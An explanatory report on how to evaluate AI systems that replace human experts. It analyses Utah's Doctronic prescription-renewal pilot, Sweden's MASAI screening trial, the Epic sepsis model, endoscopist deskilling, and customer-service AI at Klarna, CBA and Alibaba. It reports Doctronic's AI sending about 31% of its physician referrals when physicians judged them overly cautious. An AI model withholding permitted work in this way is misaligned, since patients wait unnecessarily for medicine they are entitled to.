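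The clinic can test its auditors by planting cases with known answers. It takes old calls whose outcomes it has confirmed, attaches a wrong decision to some of them, and mixes them with the week's real audits. If auditors catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%. If they also report errors on 3% of real calls, and never mark a correct decision as wrong, the true error rate is about 3% ÷ 0.75 = 4%. With only 40 planted errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4% to 4.9%, even before allowing for chance in the audit sample.

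The clinic should also plant correct decisions, because auditors may mark some of those as wrong. The full correction is:

true error rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If auditors wrongly object to 1% of correct decisions, the estimate falls from 4% to (3 − 1) / (75 − 1), or about 2.7%. Even this small false-alarm rate matters because correct decisions far outnumber errors.

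Planted errors need to resemble the replica's real ones. Auditors who catch every absurd decision may still miss a heart attack that the software plausibly labels as indigestion. The clinic can include past errors revealed by later diagnoses and extra examples of rare, dangerous conditions. It can use the same cases to test an AI grader.

Auditors also need to stay good at the job. Some endoscopists seem to have become less skilled at working without AI after using it. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that organisations require professionals to practise high-impact tasks regularly without AI. Auditors get some of this practice when they judge recorded calls before seeing the software's answer. They could also take the live calls that the clinic keeps with nurses for comparison.

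## What has happened where AI took over clinical decisions?

Few health services have let AI make a whole clinical decision without a doctor, leaving aside insurers that use algorithms in refusing claims. Utah has gone furthest by letting AI renew prescriptions, but doctors were still checking every renewal seven months after the launch. Sweden has handed less over to AI, but has much better evidence that the change did no harm.

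### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah residents became able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI health service, for $4. The law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials suspend particular rules while a company tests a product. The AI may extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Its list of about 190 medicines includes antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

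The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the old label or pill bottle.
2. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records.
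3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either recommends renewal or refers the case to a physician.

The agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
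| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts of the phases differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that the AI could approve some renewals without physician sign-off, although this was planned for later phases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the first phase as 250 requests in each group of medicines, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two. The agreement allows officials to amend the plan in writing, so some accounts may reflect later changes.

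### What the agreement figures measure

Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. The top diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases. Diagnoses therefore differed in about 95 cases and treatment plans in only four, so at least 91 patients had matching plans despite different diagnoses. That may be harmless, since many minor illnesses need the same treatment, but it makes 99.2% agreement easy to reach. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them.

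Urgent care also differs from renewing a prescription, because an urgent-care clinician deals with a new complaint, while a doctor renewing a blood-pressure drug needs to know what has changed since the last visit.

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months of actual renewals. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed those cases, bringing the share of recommended renewals approved by either physician to 97%. Physicians agreed with 69% of the referrals and called 31% overly cautious.

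These percentages have different denominators, so it helps to convert them into cases.

| Outcome | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither physician agrees | 22 |
| AI refers the case, physician agrees | 193 |
| AI refers the case, physician finds this overly cautious | 87 |

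The AI and the first physician agreed on 655 + 193 = 848 cases, or about 85%, which is the closest available measure of fidelity here. If we assume physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the "overly cautious" cases, a rule that renewed every prescription would have matched them on 742 cases, or 74%. The AI therefore distinguished between cases to some extent, and it was too cautious more often than too lenient, at least by the physicians' standard.

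The 97% is higher mainly because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could remove objections but never add any. If the second physician had reviewed all the recommended renewals and also questioned 9%, both physicians would have approved only 85% of them. The same AI could score 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether a renewal needs approval from both physicians, only the first, or either one.

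These figures all measure whether physicians found the AI's decision reasonable given the information it had collected, not whether the decision was accurate. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the reviewer had no way of knowing about it. Nobody has reported how these patients fared compared with similar patients whose own doctors renewed their prescriptions.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they were reviewing decisions the AI had already made. They questioned 9% of the renewals and criticised nearly a third of the referrals, so they didn't simply approve everything. But a company's own physicians may be slow to find fault with its product, and even if they were independent, automation bias could make them too ready to accept the AI's decisions.

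The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is sensible but would have been stronger if the reviewers had judged the requests blind.

### What 250 cases can rule out

By the rule of three, 250 reviews without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious error rate of 1.2%. If Doctronic renewed 10,000 prescriptions a year, that could mean 120 serious errors a year. A system that made one serious error in every 200 renewals would have a 29% chance of making none in 250 reviews.

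The reviews give even less information about particular drugs. With 250 patients and about 190 medicines, there is on average little more than one patient per medicine, and most requests will be for common drugs. If 4% of patients take blood thinners, the first phase includes ten of them. Reviewing 250 requests in each group of medicines would be much better, though the 1.2% limit would then apply to each group separately.

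Phase two adds 1,000 reviews, which could lower the overall limit to about 0.24%. However, the patient may already have taken the medicine by the time the physician finds a mistake.

How quickly the third phase can detect a rise in errors depends on the number of renewals. Nonalgorithmic cites state data, obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and published by the radio station KUER, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 renewals between January and September. That is under 70 a month, so a 10% sample would contain at most seven. At that rate, it would take nearly five years to collect the 390 or so reviews needed to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. A larger service would collect them sooner, but more patients would receive wrong renewals in the meantime.

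The agreement includes other checks in the third phase, such as an AI judge that reviews every conversation, and pharmacists can send any renewal to a physician. It also includes measures of customer satisfaction and the time each renewal takes, but these are unlikely to reveal a dose that is no longer right.

### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and new drug interactions, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that the state had not consulted it.

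The state replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI had to show consistent safety before phase two could start, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks. The state invited the board to examine the data and future proposals.

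The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but a weaker one to the board's main objection, which concerns a renewal with no physician involved. If phase one is safe because physicians check every decision, its safety record can't show that the AI is safe without them. The decisions that physicians overruled could show this, together with an independent estimate of how many mistakes they missed.

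People also disagreed about who should judge the evidence. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The state has since named clinicians to an advisory group and started a third-party evaluation. In its own letter to the licensing board, the American College of Physicians (ACP) opposes moving to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

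### Blood tests the AI may never receive

The dispute is partly about what a doctor normally knows when renewing a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts that a full health record can contain facts missing from Surescripts, such as falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention these, the AI may not learn of them. These are broken-leg cases, and they should be more common among people who have taken the same medicine for years.

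But the memorandum also argues that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. Without Doctronic, they could face a long wait or get no medicine, and missed medication also does serious harm.

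This is a reasonable argument about which experts to compare the AI with, but it has limits. The memorandum acknowledges that pharmacists and emergency doctors can talk to the patient face to face, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles. It also says the list of medicines excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors set using blood tests, and the memorandum proposes blood tests for patients taking blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone.

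Officials considered requiring access to health records, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if they declined. They also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding for people on blood thinners.

Better questions would help, but they can't supply test results that the patient doesn't know. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August and quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that the AI had access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. For example, a rule to refer patients with poor kidney function won't help a patient whose kidney test results the AI doesn't receive.

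### Results after the summer

Later figures show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, or about a quarter at most. This doesn't necessarily contradict the May finding that it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, because many requests could have ended before the AI reached a decision. For example, a patient might have failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. But the service improves access less if it completes only a quarter of requests than it would if it completed 72%.

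Physicians flagged 13 of the reviewed renewals for safety concerns, and both reviewers disagreed with the AI on each one. If they reviewed no more than 600 renewals, they flagged at least 2%, which is consistent with the 3% that neither physician approved in the first five months. Doctronic reports no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious incidents and rated the disagreements up to then as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. It also acknowledged that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's results for the state.

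The system may also change before anyone finishes checking it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the AI to approve more medications, in response to the referrals that physicians found overly cautious. This would help patients who had to wait unnecessarily, but reviews of the more cautious version would not show how often the new one was wrong. State officials have said they are in no hurry to make the AI less cautious. TechTarget quotes the Stanford health law researcher Michelle Mello on "scope creep", in which a supplier significantly changes an accepted product with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

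Utah is extending the approach with projects in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). The acne project lets an AI issue first prescriptions instead of renewals, but doctors must review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026).

### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, avoided most of these problems because it had a control group and the researchers waited for the outcomes that mattered.

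In standard screening there, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the software had marked as suspicious. So the AI replaced most second readings but never cleared a woman on its own.

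Hernström and colleagues reported the number of readings and the cancers found at screening in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings | 82 | 93 |
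| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers doesn't by itself prove that screening improved, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The researchers therefore used the number of *interval cancers* as their main measure. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. If the single readings had missed dangerous tumours, many of those tumours should have shown up as interval cancers within two years.

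The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI group met the test for non-inferiority because the upper limit of 1.18 was below the margin of 1.20 that the researchers had set. If the true ratio were 1.18, AI-supported reading would lead to about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes 1.

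Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused harm. Telling these two groups apart will take longer follow-up. The trial took place in one country, with one AI product and experienced radiologists, so a hospital with different equipment or staff should check its own results.

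Mammography suits this kind of replacement unusually well. The image contains most of what a second radiologist would use, so the software lacks much less information than Doctronic does when it can't see a blood test. A missed cancer is also usually found eventually, whichever group the woman was in. Because some women continued to have two human readers, the researchers could compare AI-supported reading with current practice instead of an old record. Even so, more than three years passed between the last screenings and the final results. The trial supports using AI to share the work with radiologists, but it doesn't show how well the AI would do alone.

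### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have also adopted clinical AI on much weaker evidence. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large US supplier of health-record software, built a model that calculated hospital patients' risk of sepsis and could alert staff when the risk was high. Hundreds of hospitals used it. The model predicts an outcome instead of imitating doctors' decisions, so it isn't a replica, but its history shows how much a developer's figures can differ from the results in a particular hospital.

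In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

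Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. About one alert in eight was correct. Wong and colleagues also compared the model with what doctors were already doing. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics, or 7% of those with sepsis. For most of the rest, it either raised no alert or flagged sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

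The two sets of figures differ partly because Epic's developers used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

The model also used doctors' actions, such as orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a rise in the score at that point gives the doctor little new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined this at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The AUC was about 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC was close to chance when they left out scores from after a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection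 in the blood.

A replica tested on the nurses' old calls could have the same hidden dependence on experts. A nurse's question about chest pain is itself a sign of worry, and the replica would lose that sign once the nurses were gone.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on orders for antibiotics, and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. The 2021 figures therefore describe a version that Epic has replaced. That version's poor performance at an independent hospital became clear only when the hospital tested it using its own data and its own definition of sepsis.

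### Endoscopists after working with AI

Comparing AI with doctors is harder if working with AI changes the doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a change at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. After its introduction, endoscopists used it for some colonoscopies but not others.

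The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
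| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). There was still a fall after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software's marks become less attentive and less motivated when they work without it.

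Other explanations are possible, though. The researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, and the patients before and after were different people. The centres recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired in the second period. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

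Randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection, yet here the rate was lower with AI (25.3%) than before it was introduced (28.4%). The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would also explain part of the fall without AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, so this is only a reason for caution. A better study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups without it on similar patients.

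### Why lost skill weakens the comparison

If experts lose skill, a replica can look better without improving. Suppose the clinic's nurses were wrong on 5% of calls before the software arrived, and the software has always been wrong on 6%. After a year of mostly approving its decisions, the nurses are wrong on 7% of the calls they handle alone. In a new comparison, the software's error rate would be one percentage point lower than the nurses', although callers would have been better off with the nurses at their earlier skill level.

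Keeping a small share of the clinic's calls with nurses may not prevent this. If 5% of 1,000 monthly calls go to four nurses, each takes about 12 a month. That may be too few to keep them in practice, in which case the clinic would be comparing its software with people who rarely do the job.

Before it introduces the software, the clinic should therefore measure how accurately its nurses assess calls whose outcomes it later confirms, and keep the recordings. Testing the same nurses a year later on similar recordings they haven't heard would show whether they had got worse. Doctors would first have to update the answers where medical knowledge had changed. The clinic could also compare its nurses with those at another clinic who have never used the software, if the two clinics' callers are similar.

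The right standard for judging the software depends on what the clinic is deciding. If it wants to know whether replacing the nurses was a mistake, it should compare the software with the nurses as they were before the change. The nurses' present skill, and how quickly practice could restore what they have lost, matter more when the clinic is deciding who takes tomorrow's calls.

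## What has happened where AI took over customer service?

AI has taken over much more of customer service than of medicine. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats after one month. The case for replacing people is stronger than in medicine because many queries are simple and a mistake usually wastes the customer's time or money rather than harming their health. But most of the results companies publish come from the numbers their managers already watch, and all of those can improve while service gets worse.

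### Four common measures

Customer-service managers usually watch four numbers. The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without a human agent. Handling time is how long a contact lasts. The satisfaction score comes from a short survey after the chat. The repeat-contact rate is the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a few days. None of these numbers measures whether the customer got the right answer.

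Suppose 1,000 customers ask a retailer's AI replica about refunds. The replica solves the problem for 500 of them. Another 300 reach a person, who solves 270 of their cases, and the other 200 give up. The retailer then moves the button for reaching a person to the bottom of a long menu. The replica still solves 500 cases, but only 150 customers reach a person, who solves 135 of their cases, and 350 give up.

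This example assumes a chat lasts 3 minutes if the replica solves the problem, 12 if a person takes over, and 2 if the customer gives up. The survey appears only when a chat reaches an answer, and customers are satisfied if the answer solved their problem. One in ten customers who spoke to a person comes back to ask about progress, while those who gave up don't come back.

| Measure | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
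|---|---|---|
| Closed without a person | 70% | 85% |
| Average handling time | 5.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Satisfied, among those surveyed | 96% | 98% |
| Came back about the same problem | 3% | 1.5% |
| Customers whose problem was solved | 770 | 635 |

All four measures improve, although 135 fewer customers get help. If the retailer counts every chat that ends without a human agent as "resolved by AI", it will report 850 resolutions, including 350 chats in which the customer gave up.

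Surveys would be a weak guide even if every customer saw one, because few people answer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers of Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's main shopping platform, rated only 17% of their chats. If 80% of the customers who answer a survey with that response rate are satisfied, the share of all customers who are satisfied could in principle be anywhere from 14% to 97%.

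Repeat contacts are probably the best of the four, since a customer who returns with the same problem usually didn't get it solved. But the count misses customers who phone instead of using the chat again, switch to another retailer, or believe a wrong refusal. A retailer could find some of them by calling a random sample of customers whose chats ended without reaching a human agent and asking what happened to their refund.

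### Klarna

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay for purchases later, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. According to the announcement in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, it held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

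The fall in repeat inquiries is the most encouraging of these figures, though it has the weaknesses described above. The claim about satisfaction is harder to interpret, because an assistant that handles two thirds of chats probably gets the easier ones. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with easy queries and 75% of those with hard ones. If an assistant takes over all the easy queries and satisfies 75% of those customers, it will match the agents, who now get only hard queries, even though it does 15 percentage points worse than they did on easy ones. Easier queries could also explain part of the drop from 11 minutes to two.

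In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight when organising its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. In its results for the first quarter of 2025, however, the company claimed "no drop in consumer satisfaction" since the launch of its AI assistant, CX Dive reports.

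Both statements could be true, because average satisfaction can hold steady if simple queries go faster and complicated ones go worse. The industry analyst Kate Leggett described something like this to CX Dive, saying that customers had complained of generic answers, that the assistant couldn't deal with more complicated questions, and that Klarna had laid off service staff who knew the company well. This is one analyst's judgment, not a measurement, but it fits what Siemiatkowski said better than the satisfaction figure does.

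Klarna's assistant kept taking on more work, although many people saw the new hiring as a retreat from AI. The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) appeared in September, as Klarna listed its shares in New York. In November 2025, Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and that customers were still as satisfied with it as with people. That is 22% more work than in early 2024, but the assistant's share of chats may not have risen above two thirds, because the business was growing too. Klarna reported a 32% rise in the value of goods people bought through it in the last quarter of 2025.

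Klarna's filings give much more detail about costs. The company had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 and 3,422 two years later, according to Banking Dive, which cites the filing for the share sale. By the end of 2025, according to Klarna's results, headcount was 49% lower than in late 2022, and revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million.

AI can't explain all of the savings. Fintech Takes points out that the cost of customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, a drop of about 16%, before the assistant existed. In 2024, the year of the launch, it fell about 15% more, to $203 million.

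Outsiders can't judge the assistant's quality from Klarna's headline figures, which don't show how it compares with people on the same kinds of query, how many customers answered the survey, or how many got an answer rather than giving up. Siemiatkowski has also cited a net promoter score of 73, which measures how willing customers are to recommend a company. But that score covers all of Klarna, and people may recommend it for its payment plans without ever contacting customer service.

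### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In late July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia put 45 customer-service jobs under review after it introduced a voice bot to sort incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). According to the union, the bank had said the bot was saving 2,000 calls a week (Bloomberg, *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*).

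Staff who answered the phones reported the opposite. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to take calls. The union asked for the call figures, was not satisfied with what it got, and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

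On 21 August, the bank reversed its decision. It told HRD (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*) that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and let them choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank, or leave.

The bank admitted a mistake about the jobs, but its statement gave no call figures, and the union had an interest in the outcome. The two sides' claims about calls may not conflict. Suppose staff answered 50,000 calls a week before the bot arrived. If customers now make 53,000 and the bot handles 2,000, staff answer 51,000. They are busier than before, even though the bot saves them 2,000 calls. It is therefore a mistake to assume that staff have less work than before because the bot handles some of the calls.

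The staff exposed the error because they were still doing the job. They knew about the overtime and saw their team leaders answering calls, which nobody could have learned from the 2,000 figure alone. If the bank had replaced all its agents, there would have been no overtime to show that something was wrong.

The staff noticed the amount of work, though, and the case doesn't show that the bot gave callers bad answers. Agents see a bot's mistakes only when the customer later reaches a person. A company can still catch some of these mistakes by having agents record each transferred call in which the bot had misinformed the customer. The record would miss callers who believed the bot, but it would take almost no effort and could reveal a new fault within hours.

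### Assistants that advise human agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in customer service, examined a system that helped agents instead of replacing them. The study followed 5,172 agents at a large company that sells business software. The system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 further trained on support conversations, monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

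Customer service agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Less experienced agents also began to write more like the best ones. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

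Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When technical faults cut off its suggestions, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they had it. Researchers suspected that the Polish endoscopists, by contrast, had lost skill. The results may differ because the endoscopists were already experts, while many of these agents were beginners.

In early 2024, Alibaba ran a randomised trial of a similar assistant, which suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience, about half of whom had access to it. Over four weeks, access raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant gain. It made no detectable difference to how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.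 The researchers plausibly suggest that the assistant helped agents understand and explain things faster but couldn't offer customers anything new, because company rules about who could have a refund stayed the same.

The average again hid a decline among the best agents. In the top fifth of agents by earlier ratings, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. In the bottom fifth, ratings rose by 0.81 points.

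Ni and colleagues suspect that the loss arose because the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served the top agents well, although they didn't test this directly. When top agents used the assistant, they spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. Bad suggestions don't seem to explain the loss. The top agents used the suggestions in only 18% of chats, against 39% for the bottom fifth, and the assistant's diagnoses matched the agents' own about as often in both groups.

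### From helping to replacing

These studies give some support for replacing agents. Beginners improved a lot when they followed the AI's suggestions, so the suggestions must have contained useful knowledge the beginners lacked. A replica built on the same system might well handle common problems better than a new recruit.

However, results for agents who use an AI assistant don't show how well the assistant would perform alone. Suppose unaided agents give a wrong answer in 4% of chats. The company gives them an assistant whose suggestions are wrong in 10% of chats, and the agents correct four out of five of its mistakes. Customers now get wrong answers in 2% of chats, so the assistant appears to have halved the error rate. If the company then removes the agents and lets the AI reply directly, the error rate rises to 10%, more than twice the rate before the company used AI.

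In the software company's study, the AI sometimes made no suggestion on topics with too little training data, and the agent carried on without it. An AI that replaced the agent would have to answer those customers itself or pass them to someone else, and the study doesn't show whether it would pass them on when it should.

The small loss among the best agents is also weak evidence of how a replica would compare with them. It could mean that the AI's suggestions were worse than what those agents would have written, but at Alibaba it more likely came from interruptions, which would not happen if AI replaced the agents. Measuring the AI alone requires a comparison in which it replies to customers itself.

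When AI replaces experts, they stop producing the new decisions needed to retrain it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI that only assists experts could also reduce the supply of these decisions. The best customer service agents increasingly followed the AI assistant, even though it made their conversations slightly worse. If these agents stop working out their own answers, later versions of the AI will have fewer good examples to learn from and may be worse at new problems.

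### AI against human agents

The second Alibaba experiment comes much closer to testing replacement. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 647 Taobao agents to two groups. In one group, an AI system conducted the chats about standard problems while agents supervised and took over when necessary. In the other, agents handled every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats, about 6% of which concerned problems the AI was allowed to handle.

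On those chats, customers' ratings were 0.41 points lower in the AI group, a large drop relative to the average rating of 3.57. The chats were also about 15% shorter (the paper reports a difference of 0.168 in log duration).

The drop doesn't show in the average rating for all chats together, which was, if anything, slightly higher in the AI group. The AI's chats were too few to affect the average much. Agents in that group also got ratings 0.09 points higher on the problems they still handled alone, apparently because the AI had freed some of their attention. The company might reasonably judge this benefit worth the drop.

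The share of customers who contacted customer service again within a week rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval about −0.6 to +5.2). The trial therefore can't rule out a rise of five points, and it would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of two points. The rise was significant when the researchers repeated the analysis using hourly instead of daily figures.

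Wang and colleagues then sorted the 11,069 chats that the AI had started by how they ended, and matched each one with a similar chat that an agent in the other group had handled. The table converts the changes in duration into ordinary percentages.

| How the chat ended | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.86 |
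| Software called the agent to a problem beyond the AI | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Agent chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software called the agent to a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

The chats that the AI finished alone would look like its greatest success on most dashboards, because they took about half the time and brought no clear rise in repeat contacts. Yet they account for roughly two thirds of the fall in ratings. Because repeat contacts were no higher, Wang and colleagues think that customers disliked how the AI communicated, not what it did for them. That may be right, but these were probably the easier cases. If so, human agents might have had fewer repeat contacts on these cases than on the matched chats, and the AI may have left some problems unsolved even though its rate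 was no higher.

Human supervision worked well when the AI had reached the limit of its abilities and badly when the customer was already annoyed. Agents who took over from the AI after the customer became annoyed wrote fewer messages and proposed fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought the chat couldn't be saved. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these agents, since the researchers chose their chats because the customer had become frustrated, and many customers in the matched chats had not. Still, agents who stepped in on their own judgment did so earlier and had better results, so a company could try training its software to call for help at the first sign of annoyance.

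The experiment lasted 17 days and tested an AI system from 2024 on a small set of standard problems. Current models are far more capable and may communicate better, which could remove much of the gap in ratings. Alibaba can't easily repeat the comparison because it gave the system to all its agents the day after the experiment ended.

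## What does automated financial advice show?

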